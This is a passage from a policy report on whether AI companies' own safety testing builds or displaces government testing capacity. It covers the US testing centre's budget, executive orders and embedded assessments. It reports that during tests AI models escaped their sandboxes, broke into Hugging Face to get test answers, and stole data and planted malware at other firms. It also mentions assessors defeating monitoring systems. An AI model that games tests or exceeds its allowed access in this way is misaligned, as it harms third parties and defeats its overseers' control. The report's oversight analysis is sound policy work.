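### Did private testing create the conditions for its own success?

In all these cases, someone other than the company could check its results. The NRC had its own inspectors, the ECB had staff who could examine a model in detail, and the FDA had reviewers who could reanalyse a trial. Gujarat is a partial exception, because engineering colleges did the checking instead of the regulator's own staff. A regulator may be able to rely on outside technical staff if the companies it regulates don't choose or pay them.

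A right to inspect was just as important. Auditors in Gujarat and inspectors at nuclear plants didn't need a company's invitation to return. Regulators could also take steps that companies wanted to avoid, such as refusing to approve a drug or cutting off a factory's electricity. Even INPO, which has no legal powers, has the support of insurers and a public regulator that has such powers.

These conditions are not enough by themselves. Gujarat's pollution board could impose strong penalties throughout the years when auditors were making up readings. The FAA had experts, access and the power to ground aircraft, and still misunderstood the 737 MAX. Regulators also need accurate information about the relevant danger, and they may not get it if companies control what inspectors learn.

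Private testing did not create most of these conditions. The NRC was licensing and inspecting plants before INPO existed. Thirty years before it introduced the fees, Congress gave the FDA the power to demand proof that medicines work. The ECB became a bank supervisor because of a financial crisis, years after banks had started using their own models. In Gujarat, a court created the audit programme, and private auditors did little for public oversight until the board and outside researchers changed how the auditors were chosen and paid.

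Private activity added to public capacity in two ways. Drug companies' fees paid for FDA reviewers, and banks' use of models gave supervisors a reason to employ people who understood them. Both gains depended on law. Without it, companies could have kept the money and the models to themselves, but Congress ordered the FDA to spend the fees on reviewers, and banking rules required supervisors to approve the models.

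These cases are a biased sample, because people write about arrangements that lasted. They show that private testing and strong public oversight can coexist, but not how often private testing leads to strong oversight where there was none before. Short and Toffel's data are more useful on this point because they include plants that broke their promises. The plants that most needed to improve were the least likely to keep those promises, so a government without its own inspectors would learn the least about the companies that most needed oversight.

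AI companies began testing before most governments met the conditions for success, so the older cases are poor evidence that company testing will lead to public capacity without further government action. Drug fees are one possible model for that action. Congress made drug companies pay the fees, let the FDA choose the reviewers, and required the government to keep up its own spending on the same work.

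## What do AI companies' own tests cover, and how far could a government rely on them?

Nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors could use companies' own tests because they could check them. Whether a government could do the same with frontier AI depends on what the companies test, who decides what a result means, and how much outsiders can see. Since the summer of 2026, the leading companies have let outsiders see more, partly because their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

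### What companies test for, and when

Developers mostly test for dangers they have named in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found in December 2025 that their safety frameworks tend to concentrate on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The leading developers also test whether a model can carry out long tasks alone, deceives the people supervising it, or could take over the work of AI researchers. They report results in system cards published with new models. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it uses its evidence to argue how dangerous its models are.

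Outside assessors add to these tests. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and it treats this work as a supplement to the tests in its own framework. For GPT-5, outside teams looked at areas including hacking, scheming and planning laboratory experiments. In 2026, METR published summaries of its pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

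Until recently, outside testers often got only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then, employees may have been using the model for a long time, and the tests come too late to catch harm from that use.

A score also depends on the software around the model, which OpenAI calls the harness. The harness lets the model use tools, keep track of a long task and recover from mistakes, and the same model can do much better with a different one. OpenAI wants evaluation reports to state what claim a test was meant to support. A government would need to know both that claim and which harness was used to reuse a company's score.

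### How one result became a decision

Turning a test score into a decision can take a lot of judgement. In early 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research, which might let AI improve faster than anyone could make it safe. The model did so well on the automated tests that they were no longer informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

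The Anthropic employees who answered the survey knew the work better than any outside test designer, but they worked for the company that wanted to sell the model. A government could not repeat the survey, because none of its employees use Anthropic's models to do Anthropic's research.

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of this kind of automation leading to catastrophe was low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For the review, METR had read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It then wrote an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR published both reviews in May, too late to affect the original decision, though they could still help improve the argument.

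By August, Anthropic was assessing how much AI was already speeding up its research. Publicly, the company wrote that the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

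The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but people who read only the public version could not have known how close the decision was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had set that threshold, gathered the evidence and made the decision. METR's only recourse was to disagree publicly, in November.

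### What companies have promised to do

Safety frameworks are supposed to limit this discretion by fixing in advance what a company will do about a bad result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers from SaferAI, an AI risk management group, examines how well they do so. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supports each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons so that others can check them.

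Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent. The criteria are therefore demanding, but the median company could triple its score by adopting practices that other companies already use. The gap between the median and best-practice scores was widest in risk governance, where they were 20 and 75 percent.

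By the researchers' standard, a good framework states how much risk the company will accept, names a measurable warning sign and the safeguard that must be in place once it appears, and commits the company to pausing if the safeguard isn't ready. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody had yet identified. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and it was often unclear who could veto a release. OpenAI's promise on third-party replication, mentioned earlier, is similarly weak.

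These are scores for documents, and a company may do more than its documents promise. Anthropic's framework mentions outside evaluation only "as appropriate", yet the company gave METR unusually deep access in 2026. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a company tests badly, but better evidence that a government could not count on the testing to continue or predict how the company would act on the results. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to do something "as appropriate".

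The SaferAI researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. In February 2026, after the study, Anthropic, which had the highest score of the twelve, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A government that had relied on the best framework available would therefore have lost one of its most important promises within months. Critics organised by the Center for AI Safety cited the decision against Anthropic in November. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a different unilateral commitment, to let independent assessors work inside the company.

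### Assessors inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees doing similar work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, argues that outsiders can't otherwise assess risks that depend on how a company uses its own models. For example, a model might behave well in a test while the company's monitoring fails to detect what it does elsewhere. Working on site also reduces the risk that sensitive information leaks, although the assessors see more of it.

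In the first such assessment, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later sent one person each to do the same at OpenAI, and METR again reported new weaknesses. An outside test of the finished model would miss faults of this kind.

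METR began a larger assessment at Anthropic in August. The assessment used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have employee-like access, and named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators.

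Anthropic grants METR access and, according to Brinsa, could decline individual requests during the August assessment. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR decides what to conclude and can publish without the company's permission. But Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

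In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors speed up. METR was allowed to say where redactions mattered to its conclusions, so readers can tell which conclusions depend on evidence they cannot see.

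Two weeks earlier, METR had published a review under terms that looked worse. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, whereas the later team saw internal training data and the scores of unreleased models. Deeper access gives a company more to redact, so better-informed assessors can publish conclusions that are harder to check.

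OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced agreements on differing terms with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, due to start in early December, to examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to employee-like access.

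Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo will publish two reports. According to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

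METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for success) for misbehaviour, setting its own priorities within an agreed scope. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that Mowshowitz thinks looks like contract work. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

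The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit because companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside can test them. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the published terms include no government recipient. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and only a narrow right to redact. It also recommends telling a government body about serious problems that the company has failed to fix.

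### When models broke out of their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's security team noticed suspicious activity and that OpenAI says it did too. One of the models was still in testing, so an outside check shortly before release could not have prevented the attack.

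Freedman and Hadfield recount that Anthropic then searched its records and found that a contractor had mistakenly put a test environment online. Months earlier, Anthropic's models had used the connection to break into three other companies. They had stolen data in one case and planted malware in another, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed at the time. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN and The Indian Express reported.

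Outside testers made similar mistakes. OpenAI (2026) describes an incident at Irregular, a security firm that tests its models. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a wrong setting had left them connected. The fictional target in one exercise shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site. Irregular reported the incident to OpenAI on July 29.

One of UK AISI's tests also went wrong. UK AISI had given models internet access so that they could download tools while attacking an imitation network, but had not clearly told them what uses of the internet were allowed. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model used an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. UK AISI's monitoring detected the activity on July 28, three days after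 the evaluation began, and staff contained it within about an hour. They told OpenAI on August 3, and OpenAI published its account of both outside testers' incidents the next day.

The companies deserve some credit for these disclosures. Anthropic's are better evidence of good faith, because it went looking for incidents that it could probably have kept quiet. OpenAI had less choice about disclosing the July attack, since the victim, Hugging Face, had already noticed it. Freedman and Hadfield argue that no independent institution would have found the incidents if the companies had said nothing. Both support the FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress to license such institutions. Hugging Face's detection is a partial exception to their claim, but they are right about the Anthropic cases, which the public knows about only because the company looked for them and disclosed them.

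Even an honest company can't report incidents it hasn't noticed. Anthropic missed its own incidents for months, while UK AISI found its own within days. This is one comparison between different test environments, so it is only weak evidence that governments supervise tests better than companies do. But it does count against the idea that a government can safely leave containment to developers because they know their models best.

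The investigation of the July attack also had limits. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI but could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that OpenAI's employees decided how quickly to resume work on the same models after a partial fix.

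### What a government could reuse

A government could save years by starting from the companies' methods. It could reuse their tasks, harnesses and test instructions, provided it also kept some of its own tests secret so that developers could not prepare for them. A public tester could also begin by looking for the weaknesses that METR found in monitoring systems.

A government could usually accept a company's finding that a model is dangerous. If testers got a model to break into a well-defended network, then the model can do it, whoever ran the test. A finding that a model can't do something is much weaker evidence, because the testers may have given it too little computing power or a poor harness. In UK AISI's simulated attacks, for example, models did better with a larger token budget. A government would therefore need to repeat tests with reassuring results, or at least a random sample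 of them, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

A government would also need to repeat decisions about thresholds, although it might not have to run every test again. Someone who could read both versions of Anthropic's August risk report would have learned more about how close the company was to a factor of two than someone who ran another public benchmark. For this, a government mainly needs the unredacted documents and staff who can follow the argument. It would still have to run tests that depend on classified knowledge of weapons itself, and the embedded assessments announced so far deal mostly with how models behave and how companies supervise them.

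Assessments of what happens inside a company are the hardest for a government to repeat, because it can't do them from its own laboratory. It would have to send its own people or obtain assessors' full reports. This need not take many people, since a team the size of METR's, two and a half people, working all year at each of five developers would total 12 or 13. But METR's team studied one question at one company, so broader inspections would need several times as many people, all as skilled as METR's staff. A public body may find it hard to outbid METR for them, because METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Even with enough money, a government would need Anthropic's consent or a legal right to see the evidence that Anthropic had redacted.

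## Why has government testing in the United States stayed small?

The US government is short of the skilled staff and the access rights it would need to check evidence that Anthropic has redacted. Most of the leading developers are American, yet the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, gets only $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and about a seventh of what METR raised in commitments in six months of 2026. Company testing may have persuaded politicians that the government needed to do little of its own. But the centre has also faced a president who dislikes regulation, a turn towards secrecy, rival agencies and late budgets from Congress.

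### Access by agreement

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden's administration. Within months, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate companies. ABC News reports that the companies agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's testing guidelines.

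The government created its testing institute after the companies had made their promises, which is evidence against a simple account in which industry evaluation crowds out state capacity. The promises may still have weakened the case for a stronger institute with a legal right to examine models. The institute instead relied on agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

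President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on January 20, 2025. That June, the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

NIST also lost staff in 2025. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 2,675 posts in its main research account that year, but the equivalent of only 2,218 full-time staff. The number of posts fell to 2,450 for 2026. AI was the only research programme to gain posts, from 81 to 93, although it had the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff in 2025. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so CAISI's own staffing may have fared better or worse.

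The centre has kept testing. In May 2026, it reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. It has carried out more than 40 evaluations, a large number for a body with $10 million a year. However, it has depended on the companies' cooperation to examine models before release.

Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that this cooperation has a downside and doubts that even CAISI's rigorous security tests were independent of the industry's influence. CAISI described itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Industry sources told *The New York Times* that the administration had "sidelined" the centre.

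### Ten million dollars

For fiscal year 2026, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement. NIST could spend "up to" $10 million of this on expanding its work through CAISI, with no required minimum, according to the congressional instructions in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. The same NIST account included $405 million for one-off projects that Congress had chosen, about 40 times the $10 million maximum for CAISI. Congress was therefore willing to spend money through NIST, but CAISI was a low priority.

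In 2025, NIST committed only $38 million of the $51 million that Congress had provided for AI, so more money would not have solved every problem immediately. An agency that is losing staff may struggle to spend the money it already has.

In its budget request for fiscal 2027, the administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $27 million and create 34 posts. This was the only programme increase in a request that would have cut NIST's total funding by more than half, or by 28 percent excluding one-off projects. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and published evaluations.

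Under the request, CAISI would aim to publish 8 evaluation reports in 2027, instead of the 4 planned without the extra money, and 12 a year by 2029. NIST justified the increase by citing "rapidly expanding demands" on CAISI to test commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats and to analyse Chinese models. This suggests that officials did not think company testing was enough. They also presented the work as a way to help American companies dominate the market, which may explain how a testing budget could grow while most of NIST's research shrank.

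Hiring would still have been difficult. Most of the specialist posts had salaries of $143,913 or $169,279. Hatheway writes that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, attracted by pay that universities can't match. A government laboratory probably has the same problem, though AI companies would compete for these people even if they did no safety testing.

By June, NIST officials were giving the proposed figure as $28 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) also shows that the House bill would give the agency's laboratory programmes $725 million, slightly less than the administration had requested and well below the $844 million they received in 2026. The House Appropriations Committee had approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 in May (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations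 Act*, 2026).

Congress was considering a separate bill, H.R. 9363, that would establish the centre in law and make it harder for a later administration to abolish. The House Science Committee unanimously approved the bill on June 25. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but an authorisation permits spending without providing the money, so the centre would still depend on the yearly budget.

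The bill's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" for everything the centre would have to do. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he proposed $100 million a year and then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on hiring technical experts. Brian Babin, who chairs the committee, also supported a higher figure but didn't want to risk delaying the bill.

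Company testing does not appear in either explanation. Both men wanted more money for the centre and put off the argument about how much. Meanwhile, according to the House Science Committee, members gave the centre the added task of assessing trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own.

The Senate Appropriations Committee released its spending bills on November 12, six weeks after fiscal 2027 began. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) lists AI research at NIST among the work the committee wanted to support. But the House and Senate had yet to agree on a budget, and in November the centre was still getting $10 million a year. Such delays are common in American budgeting, but they do more harm to a body whose subject changes every few months.

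### A testing order that passed over the testing centre

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold back Claude Mythos Preview led powerful officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, to take an interest in testing. By May, the White House had drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models for up to 90 days before release.

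*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony for an executive order, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that voluntary review could turn into licensing and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters that the order might "get in the way of that lead" over China.

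Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the review period was now 30 days, and that Politico called this the industry's latest victory against heavier federal oversight.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up the process in stages. Agencies first develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these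 partners together.

Every step that involves a company is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises the government to require a licence or approval before release. The draft that Trump refused to sign already contained this disclaimer, so it had not been enough to calm the fear of licensing.

The shorter review period may matter less than it seems. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month period in which companies released six models. The government could have had all six under review at once if each review took 90 days, but only about two at a time if each took 30. It would have had the same number of models to test either way, so with 30-day reviews it would have needed enough staff to finish each one in a third of the time. UK AISI said in 2024 that full expert red-teaming took several weeks. That would fit into 30 days but leave little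 time to check whether a developer had fixed the problems testers found.

A larger problem for CAISI was that the order put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of the work. These agencies had to consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order did not mention CAISI, which already had testing agreements with five developers.

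The order also provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it is unclear what resources agencies will have for the tests. The Service also warns that a voluntary scheme will miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short.

The NSA has expertise in hacking, but its director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that there are no outside experts in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers.

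### Why the centre stopped publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI could still test models and share its results within the government.

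Secrecy explains this change better than company testing does. The instruction came within days of an order classifying the government's cyber tests, reportedly to carry out that order. Officials also feared that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A detailed evaluation could help such people choose a model or get around its safeguards.

But fear of helping attackers does not justify withholding every result. CAISI had published research on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, partly so that American businesses could avoid them. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, cited this work in a June 30 letter to the White House (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He supported the NSA's role and asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible. Congress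 was still asking about the missing reports in August, and publication had not resumed in November.

Months earlier, the administration had asked Congress for money to double the number of evaluations that CAISI published. The reversal most likely came from disagreement within the government. NIST had written a budget for a public research body, while officials responsible for cybersecurity wanted to control what was published. Some officials told the *Journal* that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

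This rivalry also affected the centre's leadership. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in about April invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, to help manage the centre. That month, the centre's director lost the job within days of starting. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director.

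Trump signed an order on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior officials, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked people at the centre to report to it informally.

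Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a White House that relied on the centre might fund it generously but keep its reports secret. Outsiders would then find it harder to tell whether the larger centre was doing good work.

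Secrecy also makes the size of American testing capacity uncertain. The $10 million covers CAISI but not the NSA, which may be building a much larger team. The claim that American testing has stayed small is therefore safer for the public-facing part than for all of it. But even a large NSA team might not know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the executive order covers only cyberattacks.

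### What the companies asked for

In June 2026, two of the companies whose testing was most public asked for stronger government testers. This runs against the theory of preemption by self-regulation, which predicts that companies will use their own testing to keep government testers away.

OpenAI published a plan for federal law on June 2, the day Trump signed the executive order. It proposed making CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and requiring developers to let CAISI examine their models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses the plan line by line. OpenAI argued that the government had resources no company could copy, including classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear defence. It also listed companies' voluntary commitments and their work with CAISI among the things a federal law could build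 on. This is close to Paul Christiano's argument that voluntary practice makes regulation easier to achieve.

OpenAI's proposed centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. If developers submitted four models in a month and the centre had enough staff to test only two, the other two could legally reach the public without a completed government test. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as the centre's capacity. With the centre's present budget, a law that looked strict could have little effect.

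OpenAI also stood to gain from its plan, which would have Congress replace state laws on frontier AI, including California's, with a single federal law. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws quickly, while CAISI would need years to develop some of the methods the federal law would require. In the meantime, developers could face weaker rules. CAISI would also develop its methods together with the companies it was testing. Khan thinks the government could instead acquire the staff, methods and access it needs. Because there are only about five frontier developers, Khan thinks government testing might be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

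Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic went further and proposed testing modelled on the FAA's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

Companies can make such proposals in public while working against them in private, and the reported industry pressure against the 90-day review is a reason for some caution about the proposals. But the evidence of that pressure is indirect. It consists mostly of unnamed officials describing what Sacks told the president about other people's concerns, and it doesn't show which companies objected. Some executives had already set off for the signing ceremony, so their companies were probably willing to accept the longer review.

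The companies' proposals fit a different motive, in which a developer welcomes a federal tester if it comes with a single set of national rules that also bind its rivals. OpenAI's version would enlarge CAISI, giving the company some official reassurance to offer customers without giving the government a veto. Anthropic's version is harder to explain this way, because it includes a veto that the government could use against Anthropic.

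### The accord of September 2026

By September, AI models had broken out of tests at several companies, and Trump was under pressure to respond. On September 29, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan. Under the plan, each company commits to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the staff in charge of this enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Each company also agrees to have an independent outside auditor check whether these controls work, and to set up a board committee to review the reports.

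The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", includes no penalty for a company that doesn't comply. The auditors' reports go to the company's own board. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. The Associated Press reported that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to.

Trump praised the companies' self-policing and told reporters that outsiders could not easily do the job because the models were so complex. It was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", he said. He added that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with any misuse.

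This is the clearest statement by a senior American official that companies should do the testing because they are better placed to. It also understates what the government could already do. CAISI had completed dozens of evaluations, and the NSA had been setting up classified tests under an order Trump signed in June. Outsiders do find it hard to learn how a company uses its models internally, but that is a reason to give them better access.

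Trump also opposed federal AI legislation, and Congress could not agree on any. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said technological change had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and called consensus "elusive". On this evidence, a law was already unlikely to pass, and the accord filled the gap. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start, and its text allows for turning the steps into law later.

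In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy, and the White House launched a Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow the companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such an organisation could take over work that CAISSI now does, or give CAISSI more to check.

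### How much is due to company testing?

The accord came too late to explain why the centre was small. Congress had set the centre's $10 million limit months earlier, and officials had stopped its publications in June. The companies' 2023 commitments came early enough to have had an effect, but the government founded its testing centre after them. The timing therefore does little to support the claim that company promises caused officials to cut a testing programme.

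Timing is less useful for detecting a slower kind of complacency. Companies have tested their models for as long as the centre has existed, so there is no earlier period to compare. If members of Congress have always assumed that the companies were dealing with the danger, they may never have seriously considered a $100 million budget, and there would be no sudden change to see.

Officials' stated reasons for the centre's budget don't support this explanation. Obernolte and Babin cited uncertainty and tactics, while NIST asked for more money because commercial models were creating more work. Nobody involved in these budget decisions said on the record that the centre could manage with less money because companies were testing. Trump's remarks in September come closest, but they were about who should supervise the companies.

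Trump's dislike of regulation is a better explanation for the centre's lack of legal powers. It was evident from the first day of his new term, and again when he postponed a voluntary order for fear of slowing the industry down. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation". But this doesn't explain why his administration asked to more than double the centre's budget. The administration has also intervened directly in the industry, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Because it can already put this kind of pressure on a company, the administration may see less need for a law that would also limit its own behaviour.

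Industry lobbying probably weakened the June order, but lobbying and testing are separate activities. A company that had never tested a model could still have warned Trump about losing to China. Trump reportedly heard the objection that government review would become licensing, not that company tests had made review unnecessary. If this report is accurate, the government lost 60 days of possible access to each model because of lobbying, not because company testing had displaced its own.

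Company testing also led the government to do more. Officials became concerned about hacking largely because Anthropic had tested Mythos and announced what it found. Within two months, the president had ordered classified tests of the same danger. If Anthropic had released Mythos untested, a disaster might have prompted a stronger government response, but that response would have started later.

The best argument for crowding out in the United States concerns the law on access to models. Because five developers let the government examine their models voluntarily, Congress can give the centre a legal basis without deciding whether to compel anyone. H.R. 9363 takes this approach. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* describes the bill as a way to strengthen voluntary collaboration with industry. If the developers had refused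 access, Congress would have had to choose between requiring it by law and having a testing centre with no unreleased models to test.

Trump opposes legislation and Congress is divided, so without voluntary agreements the government would probably have had less access to models. For now, voluntary access has more likely enlarged American testing capacity than reduced it. That could change if Congress became willing to require access and companies used their existing cooperation to argue against it. It could also change if Clayton approves a self-regulatory organisation and the administration then gives it CAISSI's work or money. No such direct transfer from a public tester to a private one has happened so far.

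## How did Britain build a government testing body on voluntary access?

Britain also needs companies' permission to test unreleased models, but it has put far more money and people into the work than the United States has. UK AISI grew during the same years that company testing spread, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of crowding out. But the institute still has no legal right to examine a model before release, and for 17 days in the autumn of 2026 it could not count on access to new American models.

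### Money, staff and computers

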